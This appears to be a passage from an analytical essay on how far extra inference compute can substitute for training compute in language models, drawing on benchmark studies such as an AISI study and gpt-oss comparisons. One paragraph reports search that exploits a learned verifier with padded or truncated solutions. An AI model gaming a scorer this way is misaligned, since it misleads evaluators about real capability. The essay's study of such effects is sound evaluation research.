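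Such a checker overstates success when an evaluator uses it for scoring and counts a problem as solved if any attempt passes. On the 1% problem, the measured success rate after 100 attempts would be 99.8%, while a user submitting one answer would be right 15% of the time. Errors of this kind affected the data behind the early estimates. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected Minerva's answers to problems on which a single attempt had matched the answer key, and judged that about 30% of them rested on wrong reasoning. They cut their estimate for 256 attempts from 84.5% to above 68%. Li and colleagues examined solutions that had passed the tests in two earlier programming datasets and found that 30% were wrong in one and 60% in the other. In their own dataset, the figure fell from 62% to 4% after they added tests and dropped problems with too few tests.

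Tests can also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues ran the correct solutions that come with CodeContests against its tests and found that at least one failed for 35 of 122 problems. A mistake in the answer key has the same effect. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved every GSM8K problem they tried except one, where all 10,000 attempts were marked incorrect because the official answer was wrong.

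### Imperfect checkers in practice

In mathematics without an answer key, practical checking can fall far short of perfect checking. *HARP* (2024), a benchmark of competition mathematics, reports that one attempt solved 57.3% of its problems and at least one of 64 attempts solved 85.7%. Voting, which selects the most common of the 64 answers, had an accuracy of 66.3%. Voting works because there are many more ways to be wrong than right, but it helps only if the right answer is already the most common one, and more votes only make it clearer which answer that is. Minerva reached 97% of its eventual voting accuracy on MATH after 64 attempts.

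Brown and colleagues measured the gap over a longer range. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. Accuracy with the best of three practical methods for choosing an answer, which used voting and a reward model (a model trained to score answers), rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. So 2 OOMs of inference added 15.5 points with a perfect checker and 0.9 with a practical one. The practical methods were partly responsible for this plateau. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's reasoning traces that ended in correct GSM8K answers and found valid steps in over 90% of them, so a better checker would have had valid reasoning to detect.

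With a learned checker, accuracy can fall as the number of attempts grows, rather than just level off. The calculation above assumes that the checker's mistakes don't depend on how much the user searches. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained a verifier to score each step of a solution and had a language model search for solutions with high scores. On easy questions, accuracy fell as the search budget grew from 4 to 256 solutions. The search found answers that the verifier overrated, such as solutions padded with repetitive steps or shortened to only one or two steps.

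Snell and colleagues also compared extra inference with extra training, in one of the few experiments with an imperfect checker from which an exchange rate can be estimated. Instead of training a model with 14 times the parameters on the same data, they used the compute this saved to give the smaller model more inference. The allowance per question depends on how many tokens the developer expects to generate over the model's life. If this is 22 times the number of training tokens, their formula allows the smaller model about 16 times as many tokens per question, and if it is 0.16 times, about 258 times as many.

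On easy questions the smaller model generally won even with the allowance of 16. It replaced 1.15 OOMs of training with at most 1.2 OOMs of tokens, so r was at least 0.96. On the hardest fifth of the questions, extra inference brought almost no gain at any budget, and r was close to zero. Snell and colleagues concluded that training and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one. Their comparison favours inference, because they fine-tuned the smaller model to revise its answers or trained a verifier to guide it, while the larger model answered once without either. Even with that advantage, the rate on one benchmark fell from about 1 to about 0 as the questions became harder for the model.

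### Perfect checkers on other tasks

Most of this evidence concerns school mathematics and contest programming. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, tested nine models on eight benchmarks that included planning, navigation, graduate-level science and puzzles with very many possible solutions. Five of the models were reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering. The researchers simulated a perfect checker by counting the best of n attempts.

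A perfect checker improved every model on every benchmark, but by very different amounts. With up to 256 attempts, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 without this training, went from 42% to 95% on an easy set of travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a set of points. On a hard set it barely improved. The formula predicts this if p is very small. If each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of solving a problem, 256 attempts will solve it only 2.5% of the time. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, GPT-4o's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, as AlphaCode's had. Newer models do far better on such problems than GPT-4o, but the formula predicts that 256 attempts will also help them little on any problem where p is tiny.

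Balachandran and colleagues also let each model try again after a copy of itself that knew the right answer had criticized its attempt in writing. For GPT-4o, this worked better than independent attempts on the easy routes but worse on the AIME, possibly because GPT-4o is poor at finding the flaw in a mathematical argument even when it has the answer. So the value of a checker also depends on whether the model can use the information it provides.

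Five checked attempts from GPT-4o came within 3.5 percentage points of the best reasoning model's average on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and the weakest model came within 5.5 points on a test of spatial reasoning. Large gaps remained on the AIME, on a broader set of olympiad mathematics, on the route problems and on a logic puzzle. These results don't show that checked attempts replace training better in science than in mathematics, because the two benchmarks with small gaps are multiple-choice and the other four are not. GPQA questions have four options, so five blind guesses with a perfect checker would succeed 76% of the time, which means the checker supplies much of the answer.

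The reasoning models also spent more tokens on GPQA's chemistry and biology questions than on its physics questions, but scored lower on them. This suggests that extra inference improves scores only a little in chemistry and biology. Balachandran and colleagues did not measure how additional training would affect scores on the same questions, so their results don't give an exchange rate.

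## Reasoning models on mathematics and science exams

A model can use more inference compute on a question by making many separate attempts or, if it is a reasoning model, by thinking for longer. The claim that scores rise with the logarithm of the compute used for thinking goes back to two charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, the company's first reasoning model.

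Both charts plot o1's accuracy on the AIME, with one answer per question. One plots it against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute o1 used for thinking at test time. In each, accuracy rises along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. OpenAI printed no numbers on the compute axes.

### What the o1 charts imply

In 2025, Ord compared the two slopes using charts that each cover roughly a 100-fold range of compute. Over that range, the score rises from about 20% to 80% with more inference (30 points per OOM) and from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning (16.5 points per OOM). The ratio of the slopes, r, is about 1.8, which Ord rounds to 2.

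Other data are consistent with both slopes. A chart that OpenAI showed when it launched o3, o1's successor, plots the two models' scores on another version of the AIME over four OOMs of reinforcement learning. The score rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per OOM. For inference, Ord also finds about 30 points per OOM for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Scores for some other models and benchmarks level off below 80% or climb more slowly.

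Ord's most useful check compares models at equal scores, which avoids slopes. OpenAI gave o3 about 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needs about 3 times as many tokens to match o3's score. So 0.48 OOM of inference replaces 1 OOM of reinforcement learning, and r is about 2.1. Ord finds the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on GPQA and on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. If GPT-5 had 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o3, the rate would be the same in science and software as in mathematics. But Ord has no separate figure for GPT-5's reinforcement learning and infers the factor of 10 from the pattern that the factor is supposed to confirm.

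Epoch AI objected in February 2026 that Ord had estimated slopes from a handful of points on axes without numbers, and that the training slope depends on the algorithm. The complaint about the axes applies only to the first version of Ord's essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, in which Ord inferred the 100-fold range by eye. The revised version reproduces a chart on which OpenAI had labelled the relative compute, and the labels confirm the range. The other objections stand. Epoch cites an experiment, at far smaller scale than o1, in which one reinforcement-learning method had more than twice the slope of another. If current methods have doubled OpenAI's 2024 slope, r for reinforcement learning is now about 1. Epoch thinks some improvement is likely, since OpenAI had little reason to economize while reinforcement learning was a small part of its training cost.

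Epoch also notes in a footnote that r might be higher because Ord's estimates mostly ignore other ways of using inference, such as taking the best of several answers. OpenAI's figures suggest that these added less than longer reasoning did, at least for o1. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74% with one answer, 83% with a vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. That is 5 or 6 points per OOM, although o1 was already reasoning at its maximum length and had less room to improve. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) argues for this reason against treating longer reasoning, repeated sampling and search as a single "budget".

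The straight lines are weak evidence of anything special about reasoning. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also by Ord, compares them with the repeated-sampling curves of Brown and colleagues, which look just as straight between about 20% and 80%. Plain repetition and trained reasoning can thus produce curves of the same shape, so the shape does not help an evaluator estimate r.

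### Counting all of the training

The value of 2 is based only on the compute spent on reinforcement learning. An evaluator comparing models by training compute would normally include pre-training too, so the absolute amounts matter. In Ord's illustration, which uses round numbers, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. This increase of 0.037 OOM gives the same improvement as 0.48 OOM of inference, so r is about 0.08 when measured against total training compute.

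The rate changes again when reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, as an xAI chart suggested was the case for Grok 4 in 2025. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute then raises total training compute 5.5 times, or 0.74 OOM. If the improvement is still worth 0.48 OOM of inference, r is about 1.6. The same performance gain therefore gives a rate of 0.08, 1.6 or 2.1, depending on what the evaluator counts as training and how much reinforcement learning the developer has already done.

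Reinforcement learning also affects how much inference a model can use. In Ord's comparison of Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its likely base model, the reasoning model could productively use chains of thought about 30 times longer, and this accounted for most of its gain. Epoch adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that no amount of inference made possible before. For those tasks, more inference cannot replace the additional training.

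### Ten times the training on a science exam

Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 analysis gives the most direct estimate of the exchange rate between total training compute and inference on a science exam. It combines public test results from the company Artificial Analysis with Epoch's estimates of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla sorted models into bands of training compute half an order of magnitude wide, then split their runs into eight groups by number of output tokens. For each training band, Ruiloba Portilla drew a line whose points are the averages of the ten highest scores in each group. The exchange rate comes from the number of tokens at which each line crosses 70% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA.

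Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached 70% with 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this gap as 1.4 OOMs, but the arithmetic gives a smaller number:

1,600,000 / 111,300 ≈ 14.4, and log₁₀(14.4) ≈ 1.16

A gap of 1.4 OOMs is a factor of 25, which would put the second figure at 2.8 million tokens. Rounding can't account for the difference. Perhaps a ratio of 14 was written as 1.4 by mistake. Correcting the gap raises r from 0.71 to 0.86. Both values fit Epoch's 2023 rule of thumb, as Ruiloba Portilla says of the 1.4 gap. But if an attacker can use 100 times the budget an evaluator tested, the extra inference is worth 27 times the training compute at r = 0.71 and 53 times at r = 0.86, provided that returns continue up to that budget.

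The uncertainty in the data is larger than this correction. Since each band is half an OOM wide, two models in bands that start 1 OOM apart could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs of training. With the token gap fixed at 1.16, r could be anywhere from 0.43 to 1.3. Another estimate in the analysis uses bands a full OOM wide. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about one OOM more tokens than models in the next band up. This gives an r of about 1, but the models' training could differ by up to 2 OOMs.

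The lines also do not follow any particular model. One point might average runs by one set of models and the next point runs by another, so the models can differ along a line as well as the budget. Taking the ten best scores favors groups with many runs, because the best ten out of 100 will usually beat the best ten out of 15.

Release dates may also bias the GPQA estimate of r, because Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models score higher with the same number of tokens. In an example from Epoch, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December 2025. That is a drop of 0.93 OOM in eight months, nearly as large as the gap that Ruiloba Portilla attributes to ten times the training compute. The estimate of r is too low if models in the higher band are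 newer on average, and too high if choosing the top scorers picks out recent models in the lower band, where good small models tend to be recent.

The estimate also counts tokens instead of FLOP. If the models with more training are 0.5 OOM larger, as the usual rule implies, the gap shrinks from 1.16 OOMs of tokens to 0.66 OOM of FLOP, which would make r about 1.5. But the rule is a poor guide to recent models, because developers have been training smaller models on more data. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrink by a factor of about 0.58 a year relative to the size the rule recommends. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, reviews studies of how to divide compute, finds no common exponent across them, and warns that converting between tokens, FLOP, money and time requires assumptions about hardware, batching and prices.

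### Models that share a recipe

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by using models trained in the same way. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted a formula to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters, all trained on the same collection of web text. The eight test tasks were simple enough for such small models and included three sets of science questions. The formula is

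L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts at each question. L is the negative logarithm of the probability that at least one attempt is right, so lower is better. The other letters are fitted constants.

Roberts and colleagues do not calculate an exchange rate, but the formula implies how it would change. Extra attempts reduce only the last term, while extra training reduces only the two before it. At a given level of training, each tenfold increase in k divides the inference slope, and so r, by 10^γ. A larger, better-trained model has a higher r because its training terms are already small. Strong Hex agents likewise had a higher r than weak ones.

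The formula also shows that the best way to use training compute depends on how the model will be used. Pre-training guidelines recommend about 20 training tokens per parameter. Roberts and colleagues find that if users will draw many attempts, a developer should train a much smaller model on far more data, because each attempt then takes less compute. A training slope measured on models built for single answers therefore differs from the slope available to a developer planning for heavy inference. Both results assume that someone can recognize a correct attempt.

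### One pair of models on many benchmarks

The two gpt-oss models allow a similar comparison at a more realistic scale and across very different tasks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training took 2.1 million Nvidia H100-hours for the larger model and almost 10 times less for the smaller, in line with Epoch's estimate of a 9x difference in training compute (0.95 OOM). Token counts are also a fairly good proxy for FLOP when comparing these two models. Both activate only part of their network for each token, 5.1 billion parameters in the larger and 3.6 billion in the smaller, so the larger uses only about 40% more compute per token.

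Ruiloba Portilla's figure of 5.15 on SciCode is a ratio of two inference slopes, not an exchange rate. It means the larger model's lead grows as both models think longer. On tau2-bench, which tests models on simulated customer-service work, the lead shrinks.

Such ratios also depend on the scale of the scores. Emadi shows that converting a score to another scale can reverse an apparent interaction between two resources without changing r. The gpt-oss scores on the 2024 AIME without tools are an example. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised the smaller model's score from 42.1% to 92.1% and the larger model's from 56.3% to 95.8%. The smaller model gained more in percentage points (50.0 against 39.5), but the larger gained slightly more in log-odds (2.87 against 2.77).

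Comparing the two models at equal scores largely avoids this problem. OpenAI reports scores at low, medium and high effort. The last column of the table uses linear interpolation to estimate how many steps above low effort the smaller model must run to match the larger model's score at low effort.

| Benchmark | Smaller model (low / medium / high) | Larger model (low / medium / high) | Steps needed |
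|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1 / 72.1 / 91.7 | 50.4 / 80.0 / 92.5 | 0.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.2 / 7.0 / 10.9 | 5.2 / 8.6 / 14.9 | 0.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.4 / 53.2 / 60.7 | 47.9 / 52.6 / 62.4 | 0.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8 / 66.0 / 71.5 | 67.1 / 73.1 / 80.1 | 1.2 |
| Tau-Bench Retail | 35.0 / 47.3 / 54.8 | 49.4 / 62.0 / 67.8 | 1.3 |
| HealthBench | 40.4 / 41.8 / 42.5 | 53.0 / 55.9 / 57.6 | not reached |

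Humanity's Last Exam contains very difficult questions from many academic subjects, Tau-Bench Retail is a customer-service test, and HealthBench scores conversations about health. The versions of the two academic exams and the AIME used here don't allow tools.

If a step up in effort multiplied the tokens by the same factor on every benchmark, r would be about three times as large on the AIME as on GPQA. OpenAI plots answer lengths for both exams but gives no table of token counts, so the factor of three is a rough estimate. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is even less reliable because it rests on a difference of one percentage point.

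The range over which extra inference can replace training also differs. On the AIME, the smaller model at high effort comes within a point of the larger model at high effort. On GPQA, it doesn't reach the larger model's score at medium effort, so the exchange stops after the first step. OpenAI says that the models can use very long chains of thought effectively in mathematics, while the smaller model's size holds it back on GPQA, which depends more on knowledge. By reasoning for longer, a model can find a proof it missed at first, but it is less likely to supply a fact it never stored. If this is right, the larger model's advantage on GPQA comes from having 5.6 times as many total parameters, and a developer who spent the extra compute on training the small model for longer might gain less.

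o1's scores show a similar contrast between the two exams. With a single answer, o1 scored 74.4% on the AIME and 77.3% on GPQA Diamond. A vote among 64 answers raised the first by 8.9 points and the second by only 0.7. Part of the difference probably comes from the format, since AIME answers are whole numbers, on which wrong attempts rarely agree, while GPQA offers four choices, on which they often do.

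From GPT-4o to o1, single-answer accuracy on GPQA rose by 33 percentage points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. OpenAI changed the training and the amount of inference together, so these gains do not give an exchange rate. But the combined change raised accuracy about four times as much in physics as in biology, on questions of the same format in the same exam.

HealthBench is the only benchmark in the table on which extra effort did almost nothing for the smaller model. No effort setting brought the smaller model within 10 points of the larger model's lowest score, so r is close to zero there. Effort did help on other medical questions in *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, where the same two models both did better at high effort than at medium on questions with verifiable answers. Both models also used more tokens on the questions they got wrong, presumably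 because those were harder, so a comparison across questions would make longer thinking look harmful.

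## One protocol across mathematics, software and medicine

Longer reasoning greatly raised the smaller gpt-oss model's mathematics scores but barely raised its HealthBench scores. Such results are hard to compare across benchmarks because developers usually run each benchmark with its own token limit and stopping rule. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), Jessica McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran six models on five benchmarks under one protocol.

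The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Two of the benchmarks test software work. In TerminalBench, models carry out tasks on a computer's command line, and in SWE-Bench Pro, they make changes to real software projects. The other benchmarks were 12 public FrontierMath problems, 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (excluding multiple-choice questions), and 100 conversations from HealthBench Hard, a subset chosen because models did badly on it. The researchers also reused older AISI data on cyber tasks, where most curves were still rising at the largest budgets.

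### How the runs worked

Each model made ten runs at every task, five with feedback and five without. Each run had a limit of 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, counting input, output and reasoning. When the text of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with its own summary (context compaction), so the run could continue past the model's input limit. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and after each one it was prompted to refine the answer or try a substantially different approach.

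Without feedback, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. With oracle feedback, it was told whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many of the available points the answer had earned. A run ended when the budget ran out, when a model with feedback gave a fully correct answer, or when another language model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

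The main analysis scores each run by its best submission, whenever the model made it. Even the curves without feedback therefore assume that someone can recognize the best answer, so they don't show how much an imperfect checker would limit a real user's results. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores for runs without feedback fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, and there was none on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct answer kept it.

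### Gains beyond the usual budget

The researchers estimated a usual budget for each benchmark from published evaluations and measured how much the score rose between that budget and their own limit. The last column of the table shows this gain divided by the number of orders of magnitude between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per OOM |
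|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench is small mostly because the budget increase is small. Going from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens is only 0.14 OOM, and the gain per OOM is close to that on FrontierMath. The usual budget of 7.3 million tokens is also generous, as it is roughly what the models used in 3.3 hours. TerminalBench's time limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes, so on most tasks the normal limit would stop a run much earlier. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research for a general audience, reports a rise of about 25% on the two software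 benchmarks when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

These averages are rough. The FrontierMath gain is 11.7 ± 11.0 points, and the TerminalBench figure per order of magnitude is extrapolated from a very short part of the curve. HealthBench differs from the rest by much more than this uncertainty, since 625 times the usual budget added a third of a point.

AISI also offers a reason why scores on software tasks rise so smoothly. Across a set of cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, the fewest tokens any model needed grew as a power of the time a skilled person needs, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. So a task that takes a person ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times the tokens, and each larger budget lets models finish another group of long tasks. Part of the gain therefore comes from larger tasks using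 more compute, an effect that Redwood Research separates from inference scaling.

### Where the curves flatten

To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the score, cap is the largest budget tested, and g is the growth in points per order of magnitude (OOM) of budget. The curve counted as a plateau if g was below 1, meaning the score rose by less than 0.3 points over the last doubling of budget.

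This test is strict given the fairly small number of runs. A curve for 100 tasks with five runs each is based on 500 runs, so two late successes are enough to count as continued growth. On FrontierMath, which has 12 problems here, a single late success adds 1.7 points and puts g at 5.5.

By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. No model levelled off on Humanity's Last Exam within the usual 64,000 tokens, but without feedback, five of the six levelled off before 5 million tokens. Results on SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

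Few of these runs used their whole budget. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept giving the same answer, including all runs on HealthBench. The flat HealthBench line that extends to 10 million tokens therefore represents runs that had already ended, and the experiment can't show what a model would achieve if it worked for that long.

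### Feedback and fresh attempts

The next table shows how much repeated submission raised the score of the first answer, with and without feedback. It also compares one run that uses the whole budget with ten runs that share it, where a task counts as solved if any run solves it. HealthBench has no right answers, so the researchers counted a conversation as solved if its score passed 0.38, the median of all runs.

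| Benchmark | Added by resubmitting, no feedback | Added by resubmitting, with feedback | Solved by one long run | Solved by any of ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

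Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where it nearly tripled the gain. Models kept improving there for 12 or 13 submissions, mostly by trying one short answer after another and ruling out those marked wrong. People with questions like these usually have nobody to tell them which answers are wrong. McFadyen and colleagues consider oracle feedback realistic mainly where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a proof. For a user without such a check, the 9.3-point gain is the better guide, and even that gain depends on the user recognizing the right answer among those submitted.

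On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether a model eventually succeeded. Models could already test much of their own work on both benchmarks by running code. On TerminalBench, though, models with feedback reached 90% of their gain by the fifth submission, while models without it needed up to 14.

Whether to split the budget across several runs also depends on the task. Ten short runs overtook one long run at about 23,000 total tokens on HealthBench and about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the mathematics and software benchmarks, this happened only at several million tokens, because each run needs enough compute to make progress. Newer models gained less from extra runs, and on FrontierMath GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. An inference slope, and any exchange rate calculated from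 it, therefore depends on how the user divides the compute. For example, measuring only long runs on Humanity's Last Exam would miss 19 points.

### HealthBench and open-ended advice

Of the five, HealthBench most closely resembles open-ended expert advice, so it is the most useful for testing written answers about biology or chemistry. According to *Medmarks*, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote its scoring rubrics. A rubric lists things a good answer should or shouldn't do, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model is used to grade which items an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

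*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a clinician describes a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding after treatment. The answer earns 7 points for mentioning fluids. It loses 10 for not telling the clinician to call for emergency help, and misses another 10 for not doing so early and 8 for not giving a dose. Its total is −3 out of a possible 25, which the usual scoring raises to zero. Most of the lost points concern priorities and completeness, and few would require obscure facts to earn.

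On HealthBench, longer runs added 0.3 points, resubmitting added about 14, and ten runs added 28. The 0.3 isn't directly comparable with the other two figures because it is a gain in the average score, while they are gains in the share of answers above the cut-off. It also counts only gains after the first 16,000 tokens. Resubmitting helped before that point, since models made 90% of the gain from resubmitting in three submissions.

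The starting value of 50.1% reveals little about the models, because about half of all runs must score above the median. The figure for ten runs is more informative. If each run had an even chance of passing on every conversation, at least one of ten runs would pass 99.9% of the time. The actual figure was 78%, so on about a fifth of the conversations no run reached 0.38, while on others nearly every run must have reached it. Additional runs helped with the conversations in between.

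Some of the gain from ten runs may be luck in the grading. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the researchers compared its scores with those of two stronger models. Where those two agreed, GPT-4o-mini scored 17.0% of answers more than 0.20 too high and 18.1% more than 0.20 too low. These errors cancel out in an average score, as the researchers argue, but not in the best of several scores, because one generous grade is enough to pass. An answer that deserves 0.18 has a 17% chance of passing once and, if the errors were independent, an 84% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. The errors cluster on particular conversations, so the real effect is smaller, but the researchers didn't measure by how much. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same check found only one false pass among 2,186 wrong answers, so the gain from ten runs is much more reliable there.

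The same noise complicates the finding that models reach good answers on HealthBench and then abandon them. Scores dropped when the researchers counted only the first or last submission, which they attribute to models getting worse after a good answer. But some of the peaks may have been ordinary answers that got a high grade by chance. In the other direction, *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a language model that picked among several answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, though they don't say whether HealthBench was one of them.

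### Why longer runs did not help

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the plateau on HealthBench could come from missing knowledge, a saturated judge, an unsuitable scaffold (the program that runs the model and gives it tools), or some mixture of these. In its summary, AISI instead attributes the plateau to weak or absent feedback.

If models lacked the necessary medical facts, more thinking would not supply them. Missing facts may explain the conversations on which no run did well, but they are a less likely explanation for the others, since a model that sometimes gives a good answer must have the facts for it. Other models' scores also count against this explanation. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) from NAVER, a South Korean technology company, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score of any model compared on a set of difficult medical exam questions (71.3%) but scored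 only 23.1 on HealthBench Hard. NAVER also gave Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model further training on exam questions and on simulated medical consultations, in which a judge rewarded answers that met a rubric. With reasoning switched on, the model's HealthBench Hard score rose from 23.8 to 51.5, while its scores on four medical exams each changed by less than 0.3 points.

NAVER's result also suggests that the judge was not saturated, at least in the sense that scores still had room to rise. No run in the AISI study earned full marks, the median was 0.38, and a fairly small model later doubled its score in NAVER's study. NAVER used a different judge and warns that longer answers tend to meet more criteria, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, and the extra length probably accounts for some of the gain.

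A judge could also give no points for real improvements. In *Are We Grading Properly*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) examined HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark built from clinicians' conversations. Many of its items give full marks for doing at least one of several things. Of 219 such items, 52 were awarded to answers that did exactly one, so doing the rest would have earned those answers nothing more. When they split these items into separate ones and regraded the same answers, scores fell by up to 15.9 points on the affected conversations. The ranking of six models stayed the same, which suggests that the fault shifts scores more than it hides differences between models. It could still flatten a curve, because a model's first and second drafts usually differ less than two models' answers do.

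The lack of a checker explains less than AISI's summary suggests. Oracle feedback, which gave the models their score, raised the gain from resubmitting only from 12.7 to 15.7 points, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 99.5% of those runs still ended in repetition. But the score was only a total and did not identify which items an answer had missed. The study did not test feedback on specific omissions, such as the missing emergency referral. The lack of a checker does explain why a user can't get the gain from ten attempts.

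The case that the scaffold was unsuitable rests mainly on Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for the company Synduct and tested its own medical assistant, which looks up documents before it answers. They report a score of 0.68 on HealthBench Hard, against 0.46 for GPT-5. The AISI runs on HealthBench used no tools, so they could not have shown a gain from looking up documents. Synduct has an interest in the result, though, and took the rival models' scores from other publications instead of testing those models itself.

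Medicine as a subject doesn't seem to be the cause. In *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* (2025), accuracy on medical questions rose with the logarithm of the thinking budget, although most of the rise came in the first 256 tokens. NAVER ran the same models with reasoning off and on. On the exam questions, reasoning added 7.0 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.8 for Gemma 4, but on HealthBench Hard, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 2.5 points and Gemma 4 gained 0.8. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B was an exception, gaining about 9 points on HealthBench Hard as well.

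Most of this evidence fits the explanation that models don't reliably identify what a good answer should contain, or don't prioritize it. Under this explanation, longer thinking doesn't correct the problem, but training that rewards complete and careful answers does. Inference would then be a poor substitute for that kind of training on HealthBench.

### Curves without a training axis

The AISI study can't give an exchange rate for any of its benchmarks because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the training compute of these six models.

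The design allows a rough comparison of rates between benchmarks because the same six models ran on every benchmark. Suppose the newest model is T OOMs ahead of the oldest in effective training, meaning compute plus everything else that improved. T is unknown, but if it is the same for every benchmark, dividing one benchmark's r by another's cancels it. The table shows the gain per OOM of inference beside the estimated rise, from the oldest model to the newest, in the share of tasks that a model solved in at least two runs.

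| Benchmark | Gain per OOM of inference (points) | Gain from oldest to newest model (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 11.7 | 63 | 0.19 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.3 | 19 | 0.33 |
| TerminalBench | 9.2 | 25 | 0.37 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| HealthBench Hard | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 |

Multiplying the last column by T would give r. The inference slopes on the first four benchmarks differ by a factor of about 12, but the ratios differ only by a factor of two, because extra inference and newer models both raised scores only slightly on SWE-Bench Pro. This is some evidence that exchange rates can vary less across domains than the curves suggest. HealthBench is the exception, with a ratio at least 15 times lower than any other.

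The calculation is only weak evidence. Developers may have improved their models more in programming than in medicine, in which case T differs between benchmarks. Newer models may have seen the public FrontierMath problems in training, which would make the ratio there too low. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro was 0.27 ± 0.31 points, so its ratio could be zero. The two HealthBench columns use different scores, one an average and the other a pass mark. All the inference gains were measured beyond the usual budgets, where HealthBench scores had already levelled off. Below 16,000 tokens, the HealthBench ratio would certainly be higher.

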